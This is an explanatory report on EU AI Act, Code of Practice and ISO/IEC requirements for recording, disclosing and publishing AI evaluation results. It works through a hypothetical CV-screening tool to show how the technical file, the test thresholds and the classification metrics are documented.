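# Regulatory and standards-body requirements for documenting AI evaluations

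## Who sets the rules and what kinds of rules they are

An AI evaluation is a planned test or study of what an AI model or system can do, what it tends to do, or how it affects people, including the method and result. Developers run evaluations before and after release, and until a few years ago they alone decided what to record and whom to tell. Governments and standards bodies now set requirements for both. The most extensive are in the AI Act, a 2024 European Union law that requires companies offering AI in the EU to document their testing for the authorities. In the United States, federal bodies have mostly issued voluntary guidance.

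To distinguish the requirements, suppose a developer gives a new language model 200 tasks that each require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable computer, and the model completes 74 of them, or 37 per cent. The developer may keep this result in its own records, with the prompts, the tools the model could use and the logs of all 200 runs. It may also give the result to a regulator or to a business customer, such as a bank that wants to build the model into its own software, or publish it on its website.

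Recording an evaluation means documenting it in the developer's own files, disclosure means giving the information to an authority or a business customer, and publication means making it available to everyone. Detail tends to be lost between recording and publication. For example, a reader who sees only a score of 37 per cent cannot tell how many attempts the model had at each task. A model that reaches that score with one attempt per task is stronger than one that needs the best of ten attempts on the same tasks.

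The AI Act sets separate duties for keeping, sharing and publishing information. Article 53, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. The provider (the company or body that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market) must keep a file of technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give businesses that plan to build on the model a different set of information, enough to understand what the model can and cannot do. Article 53 requires the provider to publish only a summary of the content used for training. An evaluation result of 37 per cent, for example, therefore belongs in the file, and the regulator can ask for it, but Article 53 does not require the provider to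 make it public. Authorities that obtain the file must keep it confidential.

### How each kind of rule binds, and who is behind it

The AI Act is a binding EU law. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also have a model withdrawn from the market.

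The Commission does this work through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Under the Act's definitions, every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces these definitions with the latest changes marked. National market surveillance authorities, which each member state appoints to check products on sale, supervise most other AI systems.

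*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the division of responsibility between the European Union's AI Office and national authorities in July 2026. The AI Office now has sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. It also has sole charge of AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore oversees a hiring tool built by the developer of the underlying model, while a national authority normally oversees the same tool if an independent software firm builds it.

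It is uncertain how much the Office can do with this. Before the Omnibus passed, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cited a report in which Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus added a promise of adequate resources but left the amount to the ordinary budget procedure. The European Commission describes technical dialogues with providers as its first tool, with formal powers to be used if dialogue is not enough.

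The Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Providers that do not sign must still meet all their duties under the Act and show the Commission an adequate alternative means of compliance. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed. Signatories make commitments that are more specific than the Act's requirements. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists among them keeping model documentation for ten years and supplying information to business customers within 14 days. Signatories of the safety chapter also send the AI Office a Model Report on each model the chapter covers, without waiting for a request.

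Following the Code does not prove compliance. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity. It therefore dropped the Commission's power to approve codes by a formal implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and providers may rely on a code that it finds adequate.

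A system or model that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the law, as far as the standard covers the requirement in question, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. The presumption applies only if the standard has been cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards, as the European Ombudsman explains. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC (usually written as CEN-CENELEC), draft the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU officials attend the committee's meetings but do not take part in drafting, and the Commission reviews each published standard before citing it.

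Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider that doesn't use them must show compliance another way, and in some cases must also pay for an outside check. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, the manufacturer of a product containing high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

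ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 develops international standards for AI. It is the joint AI committee of the two worldwide standards organisations, ISO and IEC, and its members are national standards bodies. Its documents bind a company where a contract, a purchasing rule or a law refers to them. A developer that ignores them may lose a certificate or a customer. Meeting an international standard gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act unless the standard also becomes a European standard and the Commission cites it.

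Voluntary guidance is weaker still. The main American source is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce that does not regulate AI companies. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models and works on testing methods. The United Kingdom has an AI Security Institute, and Japan, Singapore and several other countries have similar institutes. These bodies test models largely by agreement with developers and publish advice on how to test well. Ignoring the advice carries no penalty in itself, though a customer may ask why a developer departed from it. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act carry somewhat more weight, because member states must take them into account in their rules on penalties.

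Draft rules are not binding, and the Omnibus shows the risk of treating a draft as settled. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the EU institutions reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. During the negotiations, Lawfare described a delay of the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, depending on whether standards were ready. The final law sets fixed dates that do not depend on standards. The original date remained law until the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

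### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems, which people use for particular purposes, and for the models that developers build into those systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, and there are two groups of high-risk systems. The first is stand-alone systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission gives software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating credit as examples. The second is AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, where the laws listed in Annex I already require an independent safety check of that product. Robot-assisted surgery is an example.

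Both groups will need technical documentation and a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some systems in Annex III areas are exempt because they pose no significant risk, but the provider must document why before sale and show that reasoning to any authority that asks for it.

The Omnibus narrowed the product group by excluding AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. It also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the separate machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

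The Act covers general-purpose models regardless of their eventual use. As a working test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the file or inform business customers, provided that the models' weights and certain other information are public. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

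A model can enter this top category in two ways, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out. Either it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools including benchmarks, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high impact capabilities once the cumulative computation used for training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the working figure for general-purpose models. A common rule of thumb for language models puts training computation at

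C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in training. By this estimate a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and stays below the line. With 400 billion parameters and the same text it takes about 3.6 × 10^25 and crosses it.

The threshold is attractive because developers can estimate a model's training computation before the model exists, so they know early which duties to expect. But computation is only an indirect measure of capability, since better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less of it. The Act obliges the European Commission to adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page describes the threshold as under review.

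Providers above the threshold must notify the Commission. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, they must also evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail or cause harm.

One product can fall under both halves of the Act. If a recruitment firm builds a CV-sorting tool on another company's language model, the model's developer keeps the model file, while the recruitment firm is the provider of a high-risk system and needs its own file. Because the firm cannot complete that file without help, the amended Act requires a written agreement between the two companies on the information and technical access the firm needs.

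### What applies in December 2026

Article 113 of the Act sets different start dates for different duties. The Omnibus changed the dates for high-risk systems. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* has the amended wording, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

| Date | What starts | Position in December 2026 |
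|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | In force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | Apply |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus enters into force | In force |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the general-purpose duties | Applies |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | Still to come |
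| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems (Annex III), previously due 2 August 2026 | Postponed |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Postponed |

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for neglecting them. Under Article 113, the chapter on these models applied from August 2025, with an express exception for the article on fines. The Commission's powers of investigation began on the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. The postponement of the high-risk rules did not change these dates.

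The European Union attributed the postponement to late standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, which together threatened to raise compliance costs. As of December 2026, the Act's requirement to produce a testing file for high-risk systems is law but does not yet apply to any provider. For now, the Act's only binding duties to record evaluations are those for general-purpose models.

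High-risk systems already on the market by the new dates will come under the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A single unit sold before the relevant date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without the file that the Act requires of a competitor launched a month later. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

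## The testing file for high-risk AI systems in the EU

From December 2027 at the earliest, the provider of a high-risk AI system will have to test it before selling it in the EU and document the tests in a technical file. For example, this will apply to a software firm that sells employers a tool for screening CVs, which is one of the high-risk uses. The tool reads each application and recommends shortlisting or rejecting the applicant.

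### Testing and test data

Article 9 makes testing part of risk management. The provider has to identify the risks the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It uses tests to choose the right safeguards and to check that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. The provider may test at any stage of development but must test before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the wording of Articles 8 to 15 as amended.

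A metric is what a test measures, such as the share of applicants the tool sorts correctly. A threshold is the value the system has to reach. The Act does not define "probabilistic", but the word suits systems that are right only some of the time. The CV firm might set a threshold of 85 per cent. It must set the threshold before testing, so it cannot score 81 per cent and then decide that 80 was enough.

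Providers may also test a system in real conditions before sale, under a written testing plan. The Act originally allowed this for stand-alone high-risk systems, and the Omnibus extended it to AI in many regulated products, including medical devices.

Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which customers will use the system. A tool for hiring nurses in Portugal therefore needs test data that resemble that job market, and a good score on American software engineers would be weak evidence that it works there. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. This matters for a CV tool because no one can look up whether an applicant was "suitable". The provider has to use a stand-in, such as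 the opinion of a panel of recruiters, in which case the test measures agreement with that panel.

The provider must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. To check whether the tool treats ethnic groups differently, the firm needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as a special category of personal data. Article 4a of the AI Act allows providers to use such data in exceptional cases, if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The provider must protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, give no other party access to them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The European Union moved this permission out of Article 10 in the Omnibus, and it already applies, so that providers can look for bias while they prepare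 for 2027. Because the data must be deleted, an authority that opens the file years later may find the result of an ethnicity test without the data needed to repeat it.

### What the file must contain

Under Article 11, the provider must write the file before sale and keep it up to date. The file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, clearly enough for an outside assessor to judge. Annex IV sets the minimum contents in nine points, listed on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. Point 2(g) covers most of the material on testing.

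Point 2(g) begins with the validation and testing procedures. In machine learning, validation usually means the checks developers make while still adjusting a system, and testing means the final check on data the system has not seen. The CV firm would explain how it separated the two sets of applicants and how often it ran the final test. If it ran the test ten times and adjusted the tool after each run, the tenth score would be a poor indication of how the tool will perform on new applicants.

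The file then describes the validation and test data and "their main characteristics". For the CV tool, these would include the number of applicants, the jobs they applied for, the years and countries the CVs come from, and the mix of men and women. The provider does not have to include the CVs themselves.

The provider must then give the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the Act's other requirements. Robustness is a system's ability to cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies. The CV firm could test robustness by running the same CVs with spelling mistakes or an unusual layout. Point 2(g) also requires metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts", but does not name a measure or list the groups to compare.

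The last testing item is the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. On a plain reading, "all" includes reports of tests that the system failed. The test logs are separate from the event logs that Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to generate while customers use it.

Point 2(g) does not list thresholds, but the file has to demonstrate compliance with Article 9, so a careful provider will record its thresholds and when it set them. Except in real-world trials, the testing articles do not require the provider to submit its thresholds to anyone before the test. Its own dated records are therefore the only proof that it chose a threshold, such as 85 per cent, before it saw the results.

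Point 3 covers the system's capabilities and limits. The provider must state the overall accuracy it expects and the accuracy for the particular people or groups on whom customers will use the system. It must also describe foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of discrimination. Point 4 requires the provider to explain why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system. If the CV firm used a simple accuracy figure, it would have to justify counting the rejection of a good applicant and the shortlisting of a poor one as equal errors.

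The provider must also record its design trade-offs and any changes to the system that it has planned in advance, along with the tests of those changes. It must list the harmonised standards it followed or describe in detail what it did instead. The file also includes a plan for monitoring the system's performance after sale. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027.

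### What the customer receives

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a deployer, which here is the employer. The employer receives instructions for use, which must be concise, complete, correct and clear, but nothing in these articles entitles it to the technical file.

Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any known circumstances that could change them. The provider must also warn of known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The instructions must cover performance for particular groups and information about the test data only "when appropriate", and they need not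 include test logs or signed reports.

### A CV-screening tool tested on 1,000 applicants

Suppose the firm tests its tool on 1,000 past applicants, 600 men and 400 women. A panel of recruiters has judged 200 of them suitable for the job and 800 unsuitable. The tool produces these results:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable, tool shortlists | 104 | 46 | 150 |
| Suitable, tool rejects | 26 | 24 | 50 |
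| Unsuitable, tool shortlists | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Unsuitable, tool rejects | 430 | 310 | 740 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Share of suitable applicants shortlisted | 80% | 66% | 75% |

The accuracy figure is the number of applicants on whom tool and panel agree, divided by the total:

(150 + 740) / 1,000 = 89 per cent

This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 800 of the applicants are unsuitable and a tool that rejected everyone would score 80 per cent. The figure is also the same for men and women, although the tool rejects about a third of the suitable women and only a fifth of the suitable men. It correctly rejects enough unsuitable women to make up for the difference. The firm could not ignore this gap, although its size is uncertain because the test included only 70 suitable women.

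The firm's entries under Annex IV might look like this:

| Part of Annex IV | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
| Testing procedure, 2(g) | One run of version 2.3 on CVs that the firm kept out of training. Thresholds set on 1 February 2028: at least 85% accuracy overall and for each sex |
| Test data, 2(g) | 1,000 people who applied for office jobs in Ireland in 2026, 600 men and 400 women. Three recruiters judged each CV, and the majority view counts as correct |
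| Accuracy, 2(g) | 89%, with the full counts |
| Robustness, 2(g) | 86% on the same CVs with spelling mistakes and altered layouts |
| Potentially discriminatory impacts, 2(g) | The tool shortlists 80% of suitable men and 66% of suitable women |
| Logs and reports, 2(g) | The input, recommendation and software version for every applicant. Report of 15 February 2028 with the signature of the head of testing |
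| Accuracy for groups, 3 | 89% for men and 89% for women. Too few applicants over 60 for a reliable figure |
| Appropriateness of the metrics, 4 | Accuracy is easy for employers to understand but hides missed applicants, so the firm also reports the share of suitable applicants shortlisted |

The employer would receive something much shorter. The passage on performance in the instructions for use could read:

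> The tool recommends applicants for office jobs in Ireland. In a test on 1,000 applicants, it agreed with a panel of recruiters in 89 per cent of cases. Agreement fell to 86 per cent when CVs contained spelling mistakes or had an unusual layout. The provider has no reliable figure for applicants over 60. The tool recommends rejecting 34 per cent of suitable women and 20 per cent of suitable men, so a recruiter should read every CV that it recommends rejecting.

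The duty to warn of known risks to fundamental rights makes it hard to justify leaving out the last sentence, even if the provider argues that it has covered performance for groups by correctly stating that accuracy is 89 per cent for both sexes. A provider that includes the warning must still take measures against the bias under Article 10 and judge the remaining risk acceptable under Article 9.

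The result also depended on the firm's choice of threshold. The tool passed because the firm required 85 per cent accuracy for each sex, but it would have failed on the same data if the firm had instead capped the gap between suitable men and suitable women at ten percentage points.

### Company procedures, retention and small firms

The technical file covers one system, but Article 17 (on the European Commission's *Article 17* page) also requires the provider to have a quality management system, with written policies and procedures for the whole organisation. These must specify which tests to perform before, during and after development, and how often. They must also cover record-keeping and state which managers and staff are responsible for each part. The CV firm's procedures might require a new test every six months and after each retraining, and specify who signs the report.

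Article 18 requires the provider to keep these papers available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* page, the requirement covers the technical file, the quality management documents, any decisions by outside assessors, and the declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system meets the Act. If the firm first sells its tool in April 2028, it must keep the file until April 2038. Each member state decides what happens to the papers if the provider goes bankrupt or closes before then.

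The Act originally let only small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, supply the contents of Annex IV in a simplified way. The Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, companies that have recently outgrown that category. Companies that take the option must use a form that the Commission is required to create and outside assessors are required to accept. In *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, an August 2026 summary for the transport sector, ERTICO expects simplified documentation templates during 2027. The option simplifies only the paperwork, and small providers have the same duty as large ones to test against thresholds fixed in advance. The form will determine how much detail about those tests an assessor sees, but the Commission has not yet created it.

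The Omnibus also eased the rules on quality management. All small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies may now meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, which previously only microenterprises could do. Small mid-caps still cannot, although every provider may scale its procedures to its size.

### Who checks the file

For most stand-alone systems, the provider checks its own file before sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in seven of Annex III's eight areas, including employment, education and credit scoring, use "internal control", which involves no outside body. Under this procedure, described on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* page, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, uses the technical file to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and verifies that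 its development process and monitoring plans match the file. The CV firm can therefore choose the metric, set the threshold, run the test and approve the result before anyone outside the company sees the file.

The exception is biometrics, which includes remote face recognition. A provider of a biometric system may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

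An assessment by a notified body, described on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, is much more demanding. The body examines the file and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can require more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can get access to the trained model and its parameters. The body then issues a certificate or gives detailed reasons for refusing one. A provider whose training data fall short must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the body audits the provider periodically and may retest the certified systems.

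AI in regulated products goes through the procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added to the assessment. If that procedure involves a notified body, the body has the same rights to data, further tests and, as a last resort, the model. Under the Omnibus, it must also assess the provider's quality management system.

Under either procedure, a substantial modification of the system requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the file do not count as substantial.

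National authorities are the third possible readers of the file, and they see it on request. For the CV tool, such a request is likely to bring the first outside check, which may come years after the first sale or never. The provider still has a reason to be careful, because it could be fined. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, the maximum fine for most breaches is the same as for providers of general-purpose models, and the maximum for giving misleading information is €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover.

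The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Evidence on internal control will be scarce for some time, since no provider has to use that procedure yet.

### How accurate is accurate enough

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure, so for now a provider cannot tell from the Act whether 89 per cent is enough for a CV tool. The same article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15.

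Leaving the number out makes sense because the high-risk rules cover exam scoring, credit rating and surgical robots, and a figure that suited one would be unsuitable for another. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, makes the same point about the range of techniques and uses. It proposes a general principle for deciding what level of accuracy is appropriate, with more detailed guidance for particular risk areas where a general rule is too vague. This would help the CV firm only once someone had written the guidance for recruitment.

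In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the Act's articles into a list of checks. They grouped the Act's duties into 11 requirements, divided these into 48 smaller ones, and compiled 66 activities for verifying them. They drew on international standards, an auditing manual, data protection law and, where those ran out, the scientific literature. They labelled each activity as either a control, meaning a check on procedures and documents, or a test of how the system behaves. They also marked whether it concerned the data, the model, the company's processes or the finished product.

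Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. These include checking whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, looking for groups missing from the data, and applying fairness metrics to legally protected groups. The other 53 are controls, such as confirming that the company keeps records of each version. An assessor could therefore complete most of the list without running the system. This split partly reflects the researchers' choices, and they present the list as one workable reading of the law that others may adapt.

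They applied the list to a system under development at the Swedish vehicle maker Scania, which uses machine learning to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Some entries describe completed work, such as running early models under heavy simulated traffic and trying out artificial attacks on the system. Others are instructions for work still to do. The entry on performance evidence for the technical file calls for the detection rate, the delay under heavy traffic, robustness to noise, and calibration curves, which compare stated confidence with actual results, but it sets no required values for any of these. The list helped to organise the evidence, but the people building the system still had to decide what detection rate was good enough.

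Buscemi and colleagues warn that companies, sectors and member states may apply very different checks under the same legal duty. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published guides that could reduce the differences, at least within Spain. Its *Technical documentation guideline* explains what to put in the file and how long to keep it, and includes a questionnaire for providers to check their own work. It was written for Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out systems under supervision. AESIA's *Accuracy guideline* covers the choice of metrics and the qualities to measure alongside accuracy. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's specialised technical guides to support compliance*, the agency suggests documenting accuracy in model cards and database cards, which are short standard summaries of a model and its data. An Irish CV firm does not have to follow the Spanish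 guides, and following them would not oblige an Irish authority to accept its file.

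## ISO/IEC standards for measuring and reporting performance and robustness

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy, but it does not specify how to measure it. SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, has written documents on measuring an AI system's performance, measuring its robustness to altered inputs, and organising its testing. The documents on performance and robustness describe methods, but the organisation running the test sets the pass mark.

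### Types of document, status and price

SC 42 issues technical reports, technical specifications and International Standards. A technical report surveys or explains a subject and contains no requirements. A technical specification can contain requirements, but is used where practice is still changing or experts do not yet agree enough for an International Standard. Only the committee's members vote on a technical specification, whereas a draft International Standard goes to the wider membership of national standards bodies.

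In technical specifications and International Standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An evaluator can therefore skip every recommendation and still claim to meet the document's requirements.

Several of the documents that matter for evaluations are unfinished:

| Document | Subject | Type | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 4213 | Performance of classifiers | Technical specification | Published October 2022, under revision |
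| DIS 4213 | The same, plus three other kinds of task | Draft International Standard | With national bodies since mid-2026 |
| TR 24029-1 | Robustness: overview | Technical report | Published March 2021 |
| 24029-2 | Robustness: formal methods | International Standard | Published August 2023 |
| DIS 24029-3 | Robustness: statistical methods | Draft International Standard | Vote on the draft closed by June 2026 |
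| TS 42119-2 | Testing: overview | Technical specification | Published November 2025 |
| DTS 42119-3 | Testing: verification and validation | Draft technical specification | Still a draft in August 2026 |
| AWI TS 42119-7 | Testing: red-teaming | Approved project | Still a project in August 2026 |
| AWI TS 42119-8 | Testing: generative AI | Approved project | Working-group draft by June 2026 |
| 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | International Standard | Published 2023 |
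| 42001 | AI management systems | International Standard | Published 2023 |

The abbreviations show a document's stage of development, which matters when a developer cites it. ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 8* is an approved work item (AWI), a document that the committee has agreed to write. ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* is a draft International Standard (DIS). It is in its enquiry phase, when national bodies comment and vote, and its text can still change.

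ISO sells most of its documents. ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) costs 159 Swiss francs for 34 pages, and the draft of its *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* costs 67 francs for 16 pages. An employer who reads that a hiring tool "was tested in line with TS 4213" may have to buy the document to find out what that involves.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

TS 4213 covers classifiers, which sort items into classes such as suitable and unsuitable applicants. Evaluators calculate most of its measures from four counts, set out in a table called a confusion matrix. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted TS 4213 without changes as *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023).

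Suppose the CV-screening firm runs a second test, this time on 1,000 applicants for a specialised job. The panel of recruiters judges only 100 of them suitable. The results are:

| | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Tool shortlists | 80 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) |
| Tool rejects | 20 false negatives (FN) | 810 true negatives (TN) |

The main measures are then:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 890 / 1,000 = 89 per cent

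precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 170 = 47 per cent

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 80 per cent

specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 810 / 900 = 90 per cent

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160 / 270 = 0.59

Precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable, and recall is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool shortlists. Specificity is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it rejects. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that falls closer to the lower of the two.

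The tool had the same accuracy in its first test, on applicants for office jobs, of whom 200 in 1,000 were suitable. The other measures differ, and a tool that rejects everyone beats both results on accuracy:

| | Office jobs | Specialised job | Specialised job, tool that rejects everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| Precision | 71% | 47% | None, because it shortlists nobody |
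| Recall | 75% | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | 92.5% | 90% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0 |

TS 4213 advises against using accuracy to compare models unless the classes are reasonably balanced. It also suggests comparing a model with a trivial baseline, such as always choosing the most common class, as long as this is not the only comparison. An annex to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives an example with 4,964 items in classes A, B and C. The classifier's overall accuracy is 85.9 per cent, which is lower than the 86.7 per cent it would have scored by always answering "B", and it recognises only 65 of the 223 items in class C.

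A test report should therefore give the four counts, not just a percentage. From the counts, a reader can calculate all the measures above and estimate how the tool would perform elsewhere. For example, if only 50 in every 1,000 applicants are suitable, and recall and specificity stay the same, the tool will shortlist 40 suitable people and 95 unsuitable ones, giving a precision of 30 per cent.

The evaluator must also explain the choice of measure. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but an employer may care more about missing good applicants than about reading extra CVs. TS 4213 includes a variant, Fβ, for such cases:

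Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 2, which favours recall, the tool scores 0.70 instead of 0.59.

The counts also depend on the cut-off, the score at which the tool starts to recommend an applicant. In an example from another annex to TS 4213, a classifier with a cut-off of 0.9 finds 68 per cent of the positive items and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the negative ones. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises these figures to 96 and 14 per cent. TS 4213 recommends reporting the counts at several representative cut-offs.

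### Running and reporting a classification test

TS 4213 requires that all models in a comparison be tested on the same data, which must not overlap with the training data. Developers must not use information from the test data to adjust a model's settings, and nobody may change the hardware or system software during the assessment.

Overlap between training and test data can be hard to spot. The drafters describe a classifier that distinguishes native from non-native Spanish speakers. If the training and test data contain different recordings of the same person, the classifier can recognise the voice instead of the accent, and its score will be higher than it would be on strangers. The CV firm would have the same problem if it trained the tool on a woman's 2025 application and tested it on her 2026 application.

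The "correct" answers need checking as well. TS 4213 mentions Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two recruiters each find 10 per cent of applicants suitable and agree on 90 per cent of the CVs. This sounds like strong agreement, but by chance alone they would agree on 82 per cent:

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The recruiters' judgements are therefore a rather uncertain standard for evaluating a tool, even if it matches them 89 per cent of the time.

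Evaluators must also take the number and distribution of test samples into account when they make claims about performance. They should report any tests of statistical significance, or state that they did none. The McNemar test, one of those in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, uses only the cases on which two models differ in being right or wrong. The CV tool is right about 80 applicants on whom the tool that rejects everyone is wrong, and the reverse is true of 90 applicants. The test statistic is:

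(80 − 90)² / (80 + 90) = 0.59

This is far below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level, so chance could easily explain the one-percentage-point difference in accuracy. Developers who compare many versions of a model have to be more careful, because ten independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level have a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of producing at least one significant difference even if no real differences exist. TS 4213 describes corrections for this.

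The reporting clause takes up less than a page. Evaluators should report:

- the source, size and composition of the training data
- the source, size and composition of the test data
- what they did to analyse and reduce bias in the data
- how they established the correct answers
- how reliable those answers are
- the numbers of right and wrong classifications at representative cut-offs
- the hardware and software, with versions
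- the time or computing effort that the classifier needs.

These are all recommendations. Elsewhere, TS 4213 requires providers to report a few things, such as the reason for choosing a particular average when there are more than two classes. The list omits results by sex or age, the pass mark, and the name of the person responsible for the test, so a provider that followed it would still have gaps in its AI Act file. It does cover the reliability of the correct answers, which the testing point of the Act's Annex IV does not mention.

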